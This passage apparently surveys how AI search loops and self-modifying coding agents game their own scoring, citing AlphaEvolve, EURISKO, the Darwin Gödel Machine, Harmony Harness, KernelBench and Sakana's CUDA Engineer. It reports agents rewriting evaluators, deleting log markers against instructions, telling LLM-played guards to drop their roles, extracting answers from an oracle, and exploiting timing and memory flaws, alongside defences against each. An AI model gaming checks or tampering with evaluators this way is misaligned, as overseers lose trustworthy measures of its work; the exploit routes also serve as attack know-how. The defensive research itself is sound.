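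A checker can safely accept small numerical errors when a mathematical argument proves that an exact solution exists nearby. The kissing problem is to find the largest number of equal-sized spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. AlphaEvolve raised the best known number in dimension 11 from 592 to 593. The team accepted arrangements with a total overlap below roughly 10⁻²⁰, because a simple argument then proves that an exact arrangement exists nearby. For another problem, placing points evenly on a sphere, the team accepted errors below 10⁻⁸ without such an argument. The team calls these results high-precision candidates and leaves their certification to later work.

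Tao recommends either exact arithmetic or interval arithmetic, in which the computer keeps a lower and an upper limit for every number and scores the worst case. Both are slower than ordinary arithmetic. In one experiment, the team compared a fast but unreliable checker with a slower one that used exact fractions.

### A tiling program scored only on perfect squares

A checker that scores every case correctly can still test too few cases. A problem at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asked for the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. A simple arrangement on an *n* × *n* grid uses 2*n* − 2 tiles, but when *n* is a perfect square, the minimum is *n* + 2√*n* − 3. For *n* = 2025, the minimum is 2,112 tiles, compared with 4,048 for the simple arrangement.

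The prompt asked AlphaEvolve for a program that produces a tiling for any *n*, but the team scored the programs only on perfect squares. The scoring code checked that the tiles did not overlap and that each row and column had one uncovered square. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for all perfect squares. When the team ran one of them on every grid size, it was optimal for some of the other sizes and suboptimal for the rest.

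The score accurately measured every tiling that counted toward it, but it would be a mistake to treat the average as evidence about other sizes. The instruction in the prompt did not affect which programs the loop kept. Georgiev and colleagues note that the best construction for perfect squares is not quite the same as the best one for all sizes, so nothing in the search favored the construction that is best for all sizes.

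Results at sizes a computer can handle may also fail to hold at much larger sizes. In a problem about sums and products of numbers, AlphaEvolve found sets that slightly beat the known rate of growth when the calculation used primes around one billion. After closer analysis, the team concluded that the gain came from the small size of the sets and would become negligible as they grew. Tests on other primes of a similar size would probably have shown the same misleading gain.

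### Cheap language models inside the scoring environment

In two further experiments, the programs that AlphaEvolve wrote could send questions to language models. This put models inside the environment that determined the score. Scoring one program took dozens or hundreds of calls to these models, so the team used very cheap ones.

In a guessing game, a program had to identify hidden mathematical functions. It earned 1,000 units for each correct guess. It could spend 1 unit to learn the function's value at one point, or 10 units to question an oracle, a language model with access to the function. The oracle had instructions to answer simple questions and never reveal the function completely. Early programs asked reasonable questions, such as whether the function was periodic. Later ones phrased their questions so that the oracle sometimes wrote out the formula while explaining its answer.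 The best programs then competed on how quickly they could get the oracle to reveal the formula.

This is leakage. Testing each program on about a hundred functions to prevent overfitting didn't stop it, because a trick for extracting the formula works on new functions as well as old ones. The team then limited the oracle to "yes" or "no" and had the code replace any other reply with "yes", so a reply could no longer contain a formula. But the cheap model often gave wrong answers, especially about complicated functions. The resulting programs beat those that made no model calls, though less reliably than the team had hoped.

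The other experiment used a logic puzzle with three doors that hide $0, $100 and $110. One of three guards always tells the truth, one always lies, and one tells the truth only when asked about the prize behind a particular door. A program could ask two yes-or-no questions before opening a door. Cheap language models played the guards, and the program's score was its average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes. Opening a door at random wins $70 on average.

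AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that always wins $110 if the guards follow their rules. It averaged only $83, because the convoluted questions that such puzzles require confused the models playing the guards. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. In its recorded reasoning, the language model then proposed attacking the simulation instead of staying within the puzzle. The programs began to manipulate the guards, for example by telling them to abandon their roles and answer truthfully, and the average rose in steps to $110.

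The final program got a perfect score with a method that the puzzle does not allow, since a guard who always lies would ignore such an instruction. The correct strategy had scored $27 less. The evaluator made two errors: it penalized a correct solution for the guards' mistakes and rewarded a program that took control of the guards. Model judges face a similar danger because they too read text that the candidate wrote. Guards written in ordinary code would have followed their rules perfectly, but they could have answered only questions in a form that the code can interpret.

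### Proof, exact computation and samples

The strength of a score depends on how much of the final claim the scoring code checks. For the cap set, the code checks the whole claim, which concerns 512 particular points, by exact computation over all 130,816 pairs of those points.

Scoring code can test only finitely many cases, so a claim about infinitely many needs a proof. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve looked for small sets of points that contain a line in every direction, in a kind of geometry that exists for every prime number. It found a three-dimensional construction that worked for every prime the team tried that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Deep Think, another Google system, derived a formula for the size of the set and a proof. A third system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The proof for the four-dimensional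 construction was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it themselves.

A checker gives the weakest support when it scores programs on samples. FunSearch also searched for rules for online bin packing, where a program must place each item in a bin without knowing which items come next. A computer can count exactly how many bins a rule uses on a given list of items. To be useful, though, the rule must also save bins on later lists, and test lists can only provide an estimate of how well it will do that. Using held-out lists, as Google Cloud recommends, makes the estimate fairer, but it still applies only to similar lists.

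### A faster verifier and the original one

Exact computation can be too slow to use in every round. *AI as a research partner* (Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan, 2025) describes work on MAX-4-CUT, the problem of dividing a network's nodes into four groups so that as many connections as possible run between different groups. Earlier work had proved that getting within a factor of 0.9883 of the best division is NP-hard, so computer scientists do not expect any efficient method to manage it in all cases. The researchers used AlphaEvolve to lower this factor to 0.987.

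The proof uses a gadget, a small network with chosen weights on its connections. An existing framework turns a better gadget into a stronger theorem, so AlphaEvolve only had to improve the gadget. The new one has 19 nodes, and some of its connections have up to 1,429 times the weight of others. Checking such a gadget takes a large calculation, because 19 nodes can be assigned to four groups in 4¹⁹, or about 275 billion, ways.

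AlphaEvolve also rewrote the verifier, the program that checks the gadgets, and made it 10,000 times faster. The new verifier used branch and bound, among other techniques, to rule out whole families of possibilities without examining each one. The speedup let the search explore much larger gadgets. But the system was now changing the code that scored its work, which a fixed checker is supposed to prevent. If the faster verifier wrongly ruled out a family that contained a violation, it would accept an invalid gadget, and the loop would build on it.

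Nagda and colleagues therefore checked the final gadgets again with the original brute-force algorithm. If the new verifier is 10,000 times faster, a check that takes it one second takes the old one nearly three hours. That is too long for thousands of candidates but practical for a few final results. The theorem then depends on the original algorithm and the mathematical framework, not on the code that AlphaEvolve wrote. The final check cannot recover a good gadget that the faster verifier wrongly rejected during the search, but such an error only leads to a missed discovery, not a false theorem.

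## Self-modifying agents: keeping the scoring files out of their reach

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve rewrite programs that play no part in running the loop, so the evaluator can be kept in a separate file or process, or on a separate machine. A self-modifying agent, however, edits the program that runs it. That program calls the language model, carries out its commands, writes the logs and, in some systems, decides what to change next. Some of this code produces evidence that the evaluator relies on. Leaving all of the code editable therefore lets the agent influence its own score, but the agent has nothing to improve if all of it is protected.

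### EURISKO's self-crediting rule

Douglas Lenat ran into this problem in the early 1980s with EURISKO, a program that searched for new heuristics (rules of thumb) by experiment. Its tasks included designing fleets for the role-playing game Traveller. Lenat left it running overnight, checked it in the morning and occasionally removed errors or unpromising heuristics. EURISKO could rewrite its own heuristics and the procedure that chose its next task.

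Eurisko tracked how useful its ideas were. In the fleet game, weapons that proved valuable rose in worth toward a maximum of 1,000, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*. Each concept also had a slot called My Creator. At first, every slot contained Lenat's name, but over time more and more of them held the name of the heuristic that had produced the concept. Eurisko used a heuristic more often when it was credited with useful discoveries.

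One heuristic exploited this by entering its own name as the creator of useful heuristics that others had found. This was evaluator tampering, although the heuristic changed only an input to the calculation of worth, not the calculation itself.

Lenat responded by adding a small body of code that EURISKO could not modify. A safeguard written as an ordinary heuristic, such as one that looked for false credits, would not have been enough, because other heuristics could have rewritten it. The protected code has to control the credits as well as the formula for worth, because protecting the formula does not help if any heuristic can still write in the creator slots.

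### Removing the markers from a log

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that edits its own code and keeps an archive of earlier versions to build on. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes an experiment in which the agent tried to fix tool-use hallucination, where the language model writes as if it had run a tool, such as a test, when it hadn't. The agent's code added special markers to the log whenever it ran a tool. A checking function counted a hallucination if the markers appeared in text the model wrote, because this meant the model had imitated a log entry.

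One version of the agent scored highly without solving the problem. It removed the code that logged the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. A comment in the new code described this as a switch from text markers to a structured format. With no markers left for the model to imitate, the checking function had nothing to find, even if the model still invented tool runs.

The researchers hid the checking function from the agent while it modified itself. This helped somewhat, since gaming was more frequent when the function was visible. But the agent could defeat the function without reading it, because the function relied on logs produced by code the agent could edit. The instruction about the markers may even have pointed the agent to them. It would be safer for the process that runs the tools to keep its own record where the agent cannot write.

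### What Hyperagents leaves fixed

*Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine and makes more of the system editable. A task agent solves problems, and a meta agent modifies existing agents to produce new ones. Both are part of a single program that the meta agent can rewrite, so the system can change both how it solves problems and how it makes later changes.

The evaluators and the rule for choosing which agent to modify next are not part of that program in the version that Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Predict Before You Modify*, built from the released code. They kept both from Hyperagents, along with fixed language-model weights. The selection rule gives each archived agent the weight

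exp(−(*n*/8)³) / (1 + exp(−10(*y* − *m*))),

where *y* is the agent's score between 0 and 1, *m* is the average of the three highest scores and *n* is the number of new versions that the system has already made from this agent. The probability of choosing an agent is proportional to its weight. The rule favors high scores but avoids returning to the same agent too often.

The rule and its records need as much protection as the score. An agent with *y* = *m* has a weight of 0.5 when *n* = 0 and about 0.00017 when *n* = 16. If it could reset its own *n* from 16 to 0, its weight would rise about 3,000-fold. Comparing its score with a trusted copy would not reveal the change, because the score would still be correct.

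Xie and colleagues added another editable component, a program that forecasts how a proposed change will affect the result on each task. If the forecast, corrected for past bias, is below the parent's score, the meta agent gets one chance to revise the change. The system then evaluates the new agent regardless of the final forecast. An overly optimistic forecaster could therefore let a change skip revision, but it could not raise the agent's score.

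The meta agent edits the forecaster in a separate phase, during which the system discards changes to any other file. In the ordinary phase, the system discards changes to the forecaster. A new forecaster replaces the current one only if it reduces the prediction error on the next five generations without making the predicted overall scores less accurate. The agent cannot fit the forecaster to the results of those generations, because they do not exist when it writes the code.

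### How Harmony Harness restores the scoring files

*Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improves the scaffold of an agent for writing secure code. Its main experiments use two benchmarks. In SecRepoBench, the agent fills in a missing part of a real C or C++ project, and in BaxBench, it writes the server side of a web application. The evaluator runs tests to check that the code works, and checks that it is secure by running an exploit, a program that attacks a particular weakness. The agent does not see the exploit while it solves the task.

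Yu and colleagues made the whole scaffold editable, including the prompts, the tools, the control logic and the code that calls the language model. They made none of the scoring files editable. A round works roughly as follows:

1. The system saves copies of the evaluator, the task definitions and the tests.
2. A language model edits the scaffold. Each type of edit may change only certain folders, and the system reverts any change elsewhere.
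3. The system overwrites the scoring files with the saved copies, whether or not the edit changed them.
4. Quick checks confirm that the new agent starts and can complete a simple exchange with a simulated model. If it fails, the language model gets one attempt to repair it.
5. The agent works on the tasks in an isolated container with no network access and with limits on processor use, memory and running time. The container has never held the solutions or the held-out tasks.

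Restoring the scoring files before scoring begins, as in *MELD*, undoes any changes to them without anyone having to detect an attack. Keeping the held-out tasks outside the container is safer than making them unreadable, because an agent that gets around the file permissions still won't find them. Turning off the network prevents test-set downloads like those in *PostTrainBench*.

To see what the protections prevented, Yu and colleagues ran the system without the container and without restoring the files. The agent immediately targeted `evaluate.py`, and the run reported 100% on every measure. This was one demonstration, so it gives no estimate of how often agents would do this, but it does show that the rest of the system did not discourage it. Meta-Harness, which Yu and colleagues used for comparison, has no hard protection for the scoring files, so its users have to add their own.

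Restoring files may still leave a gap because the evaluator imports the code that starts the agent. Some of the agent's code may therefore run in the same process and could alter the evaluator in memory, as in the `solver.py` example.

The agent can edit its own self-tests, and the easiest way to get rid of a failure is to delete the test that produced it. The system therefore rejects any new agent that is missing one of its parent's named test conditions. An edit could still keep the condition but end the test before reaching it. This would do limited damage, because the self-tests only determine whether the agent goes on to the real evaluation.

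### Facts about the search tasks in the agent's code

Yu and colleagues also got a false perfect score with every protection switched on. In this variant, the model that edited the scaffold could read the evaluator's raw error messages, and the loop accepted any new agent whose functional pass rate did not fall. On the 30 SecRepoBench tasks that guided the search, the final agent passed every test and blocked every exploit, while the original agent did both on 46.7% of them.

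The agent's logs showed that its code was not secure, even though it passed the exploit tests used for scoring. A patch could do this by blocking one known attack while leaving the underlying weakness open. Yu and colleagues blame the acceptance rule, which relied on results from the same tasks that the edits were tuned to. The scoring files were intact, so the system had nothing to restore.

On these tasks, the Darwin Gödel Machine repeatedly produced agents with facts about the search tasks written into their code. One agent assumed that every fault was an out-of-bounds read (in which a program reads beyond the memory set aside for it) in code that decodes UTF-8 text. Another included a series of fixes for out-of-bounds writes. A third assumed that a memory block for UCS-2 text, another character format, would be one unit too small. Each assumption was right often enough on the search tasks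 for the loop to keep the agent.

Restoring the scoring files cannot stop an agent from storing facts from its failure reports in its own code, because the agent never changes the scoring files. It needs the reports to improve, and it is allowed to edit its code. Blocking all edits that store such facts would also block useful ones. A file's location shows whether the agent was allowed to change it, but not whether the change will help on other tasks.

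Held-out tasks can show the difference. Yu and colleagues used 30 with the same kinds of crash as the search tasks and 30 with other kinds. The table shows the change in the share of exploits blocked from the original agent, in percentage points, averaged over three runs. One task is worth about 3.3 points.

| System | Search tasks | New tasks, same kinds of crash | New tasks, other kinds of crash |
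|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | +16.6 | +3.3 | +3.3 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | +20.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Harmony Harness | +36.6 | +26.6 | +20.0 |

The Darwin Gödel Machine's security gain disappeared even on new tasks with familiar kinds of crash. This suggests that its agents had learned about the particular search tasks, not just the types of fault in them. On BaxBench, the agents kept about a third of their gain, which was a single task.

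Harmony Harness tries to remove facts about individual benchmarks from an agent's general code with an editing step called `generalize`. The step replaces each fact with code that finds it while the agent runs. If that is impossible, it moves the fact to a folder that the agent loads only for that benchmark. Yu and colleagues saw no hardcoded crash types in their own runs and credit this step. They tested the step directly on only six tasks, and adding it improved the best result by one task in each of two settings.

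Results on a different benchmark are better evidence that the improvements were general. After Harmony Harness evolved an agent on BaxBench alone, the agent produced working and secure code on 70.0% of the SecRepoBench search tasks, compared with 46.7% for the original agent. Meta-Harness's agent fell to 36.7% on the same tasks. Stored facts about web applications would help little in C projects, so Harmony Harness must have improved something more general.

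Harmony Harness lost almost half of its security gain on unfamiliar kinds of crash. It chose its final agent using only results on the search tasks, so the held-out tasks measured how much of the gain carried over but did not stop the loop from choosing an overfitted agent.

### A practice scorer and an official one

Gu and Krippendorf (2026), in *Scattering Amplitudes as Programs*, keep the official evaluator outside the environment their agent can write to. Physicists use scattering amplitudes to calculate how likely a particle collision is to have a particular outcome. Many programs can compute the same amplitude, some much faster than others. The search starts from a correct but slow program and looks for a better one.

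A coding agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol edits, tests and repairs a program in a workspace, then submits it to the official evaluator. The evaluator compares the program's results with trusted values and scores it zero if it fails any correctness check. The agent cannot change the trusted values, the checks or the objective. This agent edits a separate program rather than itself, but the same arrangement would work for a self-modifying agent that submits its code for evaluation.

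The agent can still test its work before submitting it. In one of the three searches, it had a practice version of the scorer, while the official reference programs and a pool of test points stayed hidden. In another, it could read an evaluator inside its container, but the official evaluator drew new secret points for the correctness check. Tampering with a practice scorer gains the agent nothing, because the loop ignores its result. Local testing also saves official evaluations. Of 115 programs submitted in the three searches, 114 passed every correctness check, which Gu and Krippendorf attribute to the agent testing and repairing its work first.

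One search minimized the number of arithmetic operations. The researchers also measured running time, but they hid it from the agent and did not use it for selection. The best program needed 47.7 times fewer operations than the original but ran only 5.9 times faster. A second measurement outside the loop can reveal such a gap between the gains in score and running time, even when nobody has tampered with the score.

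### What has to stay outside the editable region

These cases suggest six things that a self-modifying agent should not be able to edit. In the selection row, the attack is hypothetical.

| What to protect | What the agent could otherwise do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring code | Report a perfect score | `evaluate.py` in the unprotected Harmony Harness run |
| Tests and reference answers | Weaken a test or replace its expected answer | The files that Harmony Harness restores after each edit |
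| Logs and other inputs to the score | Remove or falsify evidence | EURISKO's creator slots and the Darwin Gödel Machine's markers |
| Selection rule and its records | Get chosen more often with the same score | The count of new versions in Hyperagents |
| Resource limits | Raise the score by using more time or more model calls | The limits on Harmony Harness's container |
| Constraint checks | Pass more tests by dropping a safety requirement | The correctness checks on amplitude programs |

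An agent can still write logs for its own use, but protection matters when a log affects the score or what the loop does next. Before each edit, for example, Harmony Harness has a language model diagnose why the current agent failed. The diagnosis must name a file from that agent's evaluation and quote at least 24 characters from it. If the system cannot find the quotation in the file, the model gets one more attempt. After a second failure, the edit goes ahead without the diagnosis. This check stops the model from inventing evidence, although a genuine quotation does not make the diagnosis correct.

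Resource limits are easy to overlook because using more computation is not necessarily cheating. A self-modifying agent that controls its own model calls can often raise its score by making more of them. On BaxBench, the agent that Harmony Harness evolved used about 63,000 tokens (the units of text a language model processes) per task, compared with about 32,000 for the original, so some of its improvement may have come from the extra computation.

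Token use can affect how large one system's advantage over another appears. Xie and colleagues compared their system with Hyperagents on programming tasks by averaging the best score found so far over 40 generations. Their system averaged 0.306, which was 46% higher than the 0.210 for Hyperagents. When both systems had the same token budget for the whole search, the difference shrank to 10.9%. To enforce such a budget, the token limit and the token count both have to sit outside the agent's code, for example in the service that answers its requests to the language model.

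Constraint checks protect properties that the main score doesn't measure. An agent may pass more functional tests if it relaxes a security check in its own scaffold. When Yu and colleagues had Meta-Harness optimize only for working code, security on unfamiliar tasks fell by 3.4 points on SecRepoBench (about one task) and 7.1 points on BaxBench (about two tasks). These drops are small, but nothing in that loop would have stopped a larger one.

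A minimum requirement can stop a decline but doesn't reward further improvement. In a variant of Harmony Harness that required a minimum level of security, the agent blocked 60.0% of exploits on the search tasks, compared with 56.7% for the original. With security as a separate score to improve, it blocked 93.3%. The loop's designer therefore has to decide whether to treat a property as a minimum requirement or a score to improve, and has to keep the check out of the agent's reach in both cases.

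The safety rules in an agent's instructions also need protection, although they do not enforce anything themselves. Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, describe a loop that restores these rules at the start of every round, so an agent that weakens a rule in one round cannot pass the weaker version to the next. The held-out data and the final scorer stay outside the workspace, so their protection does not depend on whether the agent follows the rules.

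### Does a fixed evaluator limit improvement?

A system that cannot change its evaluator cannot learn to measure its work better. If the tests are too easy or measure the wrong thing, it will keep optimizing for them. On this view, protecting the evaluator makes self-improvement safer but limits how far it can go.

The amplitude search ran into such a ceiling. One of its goals was a program whose running time grew slowly with the number of particles, *n*. The evaluator timed programs on up to 64 particles and estimated the exponent *p* in a growth rate of *n*ᵖ. With so few particles, fixed costs dominated the best program's running time, so the estimates of *p* were between 0.005 and 0.249, which implied almost no growth. Timing the program on up to 256 particles revealed linear growth, or *p* = 1. The evaluator gave no further credit for exponents below 0.25, so this part of the score could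 no longer distinguish between the best programs.

Gu and Krippendorf found the linear growth by running a separate test after the search. They could now add larger cases to the evaluator and start again. People can improve an evaluator between runs while keeping it fixed during each one, but they have to notice the problem and repair it themselves. The Infinity Machine, which writes its own tests, and the Red Queen Gödel Machine, whose evaluators change during the search, automate part of this work.

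An experiment by Liang and colleagues suggests that locking the evaluator may limit improvement less than locking parts of the program being improved. Their agent, based on Claude Opus 5, improved a program that plays the sliding-tile game 2048. In one version of the experiment, the agent could rewrite the whole player. In the other, the search engine was locked and the agent could only adjust the engine's settings. The agent could not access the held-out scorer in either version, but average scores changed little from round to round when the engine was locked. This comparison is imperfect because the locked engine was already well optimized and may have had less room to improve.

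Making more of the system editable does not always help either. Liang and colleagues gave their agents short statements of values, such as a preference for bold changes over small ones, then let the agents revise these statements while working on a programming-contest problem. The agents that started with the most successful values did worse than before, and those with the least successful values did better. Most of the revised statements also became much longer and more specific to the task.

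The strongest theoretical case for letting an agent edit everything comes from the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself. *Goedel Machines* attributes the design's optimality to this freedom, which includes rewriting the part that searches for proofs. But the machine makes a change only after proving that the change is good, so any new standard has to be justified under the existing one. Current coding agents have no such proofs. If a loop adopted new evaluators because they gave higher scores, it would select the most lenient one.

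The forecaster that Xie and colleagues added shows how a system can improve a measuring tool without this problem. The loop judges each new forecaster by how well it predicts the fixed evaluator's results, so inflated predictions don't improve a forecaster's score. The new version had lower prediction error in 19 of 28 comparisons. On 166 held-out programming tasks, the system's final agents solved a median of 13.25 percentage points more than the original agent, compared with 5.42 for Hyperagents. The system improved its agents, its way of changing them and its forecasts without write access to the evaluator.

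## GPU kernels and terminal tasks: attacking and repairing the scoring code

A loop that makes programs faster has to run each candidate to score it, so its scoring code is always exposed to code that the agent wrote. GPU kernels are the best-documented example. A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor and performs a calculation, such as matrix multiplication, on many pieces of data at once. Neural networks consist largely of such calculations, so faster kernels make them cheaper to train and run.

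### How KernelBench scores a kernel

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains 250 tasks: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 complete neural networks. For each task, a language model receives a working program written in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and has to write a faster one that produces the same output. The scoring code runs both programs on five random inputs and checks that the outputs match, within a small numerical tolerance. It then times both programs repeatedly and calculates the speedup by dividing the PyTorch program's time by that of the model's program.

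The benchmark's overall score, fast*ₚ*, is the share of tasks on which the candidate is correct and its speedup is greater than *p*. If a model solves eight of ten tasks and its code runs faster than PyTorch on three of them, fast₀ is 80% and fast₁ is 30%. A loop that improves a single kernel can instead select by speedup, which has no upper limit in the formula, so one false measurement can beat every real improvement.

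### The candidate and the scorer in one process

The original scoring code ran the candidate in the same Python process as the PyTorch reference, the comparison and the clock. A candidate could therefore alter any of them in memory, as the solver that replaces the comparison in `evaluate.py` does. The table lists the main types of exploit, and its last column follows from how each type works.

| What the score depends on | Type of exploit | Route | Does a separate process for the candidate stop it? |
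|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | Make it report too little time | Evaluator tampering | Yes, if the clock is outside that process |
| Reference's running time | Slow the reference down | Evaluator tampering | Yes, if the reference runs alone |
| Reference's output | Reuse a correct answer left in memory | Leakage | Yes, if the processes share no memory |
| Timed interval | Do some of the work while the clock is not running | Checker flaw | Not by itself |
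| Test inputs | Skip work that these inputs do not require | Checker flaw | No |

Slowing the reference code raises the reported speedup because the speedup is the reference's running time divided by the candidate's. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking agent that got a reported speedup of 93,862 this way. Checking the candidate's output for correctness would not reveal the attack, because the output can be correct.

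Test inputs can let an incorrect kernel pass even when the candidate and scorer are separate. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves all others unchanged. KernelBench's random test inputs were all between 0 and 1, so a correct kernel would return them unchanged. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.5 had written a ReLU kernel that simply returned its input whenever the input had the size used in the test. It passed with a 374x speedup. Testing it on more inputs from the same range would not have exposed the error.

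### Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer

On 20 February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI presented a loop for writing kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs. The system first translated a PyTorch program into a working kernel, then had language models propose faster versions. It tested these and showed the models up to five correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, as examples for the next round. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported in *The AI CUDA Engineer* that the system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of KernelBench's 250 tasks. The median speedup on those tasks was 1.52x, but some operations had speedups of 50x or more. The company advertised speedups of 10x to 100x.

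Some of the kernels were bogus. By 24 February, the newsletter Import AI (2025) had reported that a Twitter user examined them and found the system sometimes avoided the correctness check. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* quotes Sakana AI's correction, which confirmed that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company apologized, strengthened its scoring code and promised to revise the results.

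*KernelBench v0.1*, an update by the benchmark's developers at Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes a memory exploit in which a kernel computes nothing but passes because the scoring code reads its output from memory that still holds the reference's correct answer. Zhong and colleagues list one of Sakana AI's kernels as an example.

Lange, Sun and colleagues published the revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, in September 2025. They ran an updated version of the system on the 200 simpler KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13x, which fell to 1.49x after they excluded tasks with exploitable flaws. False speedups had reached 50x to 120x.

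A few such results can distort the average while leaving the median almost unchanged. If 98 kernels have a real speedup of 1.5 and two have a false speedup of 80, the average is about 3.1 but the median is still 1.5. The modest median in the February report was therefore little evidence that the scoring code worked, and the extreme values should have prompted a closer look.

### Repairing KernelBench by hand

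An evaluator can check extreme values by calculating the shortest time the hardware allows. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations. In the number format of the Stanford lab's example, an Nvidia H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion per second, so a measured time below about 0.14 milliseconds must be wrong. This check works without knowing the exploit, but it only catches impossible results. If the reference takes 1 millisecond, a false fivefold speedup gives a time of 0.2 milliseconds, which passes.

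The lab also enlarged many tasks, because the fixed time it takes to start a kernel had made up most of the shortest measurements. The ReLU task, for example, went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

Zhang and colleagues added hidden tests that did not guide any search. They collected five kernels per task from each model without giving it feedback, then tested them on the original inputs and on three altered versions: multiplied by 3, multiplied by 0.01 and with the signs reversed. The fake ReLU kernel fails when the signs are reversed. They also let the PyTorch reference use TF32, a faster but slightly less precise way to multiply matrices on recent Nvidia GPUs.

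With both changes, GPT-5.5's geometric mean speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. On single operations, the hidden inputs lowered the speedup from 1.37 to 1.17, and the faster reference lowered it further to 0.90. On sequences of operations, the faster reference alone lowered it from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden inputs lowered it by only another 0.03. Most of the false gain on sequences therefore came from comparing the kernels with an unnecessarily slow reference, which inflates the scores of legitimate kernels too.

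The Stanford lab warns that new exploits appear after each repair and are often harder to detect, so it advises people to inspect high-scoring kernels manually. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* studies how false gains from such exploits develop when agents optimize kernels over long runs.

### Benchmarks passed without solving a task

A team at the University of California, Berkeley, found similar weaknesses in benchmarks for AI agents. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the team's exploit agent solved no tasks but scored 100% on five of eight benchmarks and roughly 100% on a sixth. The agent scored about 98% on GAIA, which tests general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests agents that operate a desktop computer.

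The team's later paper, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, describes BenchJack, which uses a coding agent to audit benchmarks automatically. The agent finds where the evaluator handles something that a tested model can influence, looks for known types of flaw there and writes an exploit. The exploit must run through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a tested model. BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks and found 219 flaws. These included answers within the agent's reach, scoring code that relied on output the agent could alter, and text comparisons that accepted wrong answers containing the right keywords.

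BenchJack broke SWE-bench, among other benchmarks, even though SWE-bench restores its test files before grading. BenchJack added a short file that changed the reported test results. Restoring the original files does not remove new ones, and starting from a clean folder does not help if the new file is part of the submitted change.

Near-perfect exploit scores show how well an agent can score by deliberately cheating, not how often ordinary agents cheat. But some published results have depended on the same flaws. The paper cites IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developers claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the official fixes from the projects' version histories.

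### A loop that attacks and repairs the scorer

Zhong and colleagues searched five collections of terminal tasks for ones that could be exploited. In these tasks, an agent uses a command line to do things like configure a server or debug a program. They told three leading models to pass the tasks without doing the work. The models could not read the scoring code but found exploits for 323 of 1,968 tasks, or 16%. One task was to write a script that diagnoses faulty disks from test data. The agent wrote a script that took the diagnosis from the name of the test file instead.

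The researchers built a loop with three agents to repair such tasks automatically. The hacker tries to get a high score without doing the task. It has three attempts per round and sees summaries of its failures. When an attack succeeds, the fixer receives a record of it and edits the scoring code to block it. The solver then does the task honestly, because without this check the easiest repair would be to reject every solution. If the solver's solution passes, the loop keeps the repair. Otherwise, it restores the earlier scoring code and shows the fixer what went wrong.

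The loop marks a task as robust when all three attacks in a round fail, and it stops after ten rounds regardless. Two additions help it find more flaws. The hacker can read the scoring code, which is hidden from the agents that the benchmark tests, and fixers working on different tasks share their repairs so that they don't each have to write the same protection for the clock.

Gemini 3 Flash both attacked the scoring code and repaired it. Zhong and colleagues then tested the repaired code against two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, neither of which could read the code. The model was given a description of a publicly reported exploit in some attacks and had to find its own in others. The table gives the share of attempts that passed.

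| Benchmark and model | Type of attempt | Original scoring code | Repaired scoring code |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reported exploits | 62% | 0% |
| | Own attacks | 76% | 0% |
| | Honest solutions | 98% | 98% |
| KernelBench, Claude Opus 4.7 | Reported exploits | 44% | 0% |
| | Own attacks | 61% | 0% |
| | Honest solutions | 90% | 92% |
| Terminal Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reported exploits | 50% | 39% |
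| | Own attacks | 39% | 17% |
| | Honest solutions | 76% | 65% |

### Why Terminal Bench was harder to repair

KernelBench's 100 single-operation tasks all use the same scoring code, so the loop could combine lessons from attacks on all of them. Zhong and colleagues measured the KernelBench rates on one task, matrix multiplication. The final scoring code for that task contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none from matrix multiplication itself. Each of the 77 Terminal Bench tasks has its own goal and tests, and their fixers could share only the code around those tests.

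The submissions differ too. A KernelBench submission is a kernel, and the scorer can compare its output with a known correct output. On Terminal Bench, the submission is the state of a whole computer, and the tests run in the same container where the agent has been working, so the agent may have replaced a program the tests need. The most successful reported exploit left a background process running that interfered with the tests, and the repairs lowered its success rate only from 87% to 73%. Ending all the agent's processes before scoring, as *ReproBAIT* does, would deal with this type of attack more directly.

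Some terminal tasks cannot be repaired by changing the tests. One asks the agent to overwrite a file several times so that nobody can recover it. Inside the container, the result looks the same as ordinary deletion, so no test there can check whether the agent overwrote the file first.

Part of the gap also comes from how the researchers counted successes. An attack on KernelBench counted as a success only if the reported speedup was at least 12, whereas an attack on Terminal Bench only had to pass. Some agents that were told to cheat on Terminal Bench solved the task honestly instead. When a model judge removed these cases, the success rate for the agents' own attacks was 32% before the repairs and 13% after. Because 13% is still well above zero, the counting explains only a small part of the gap.

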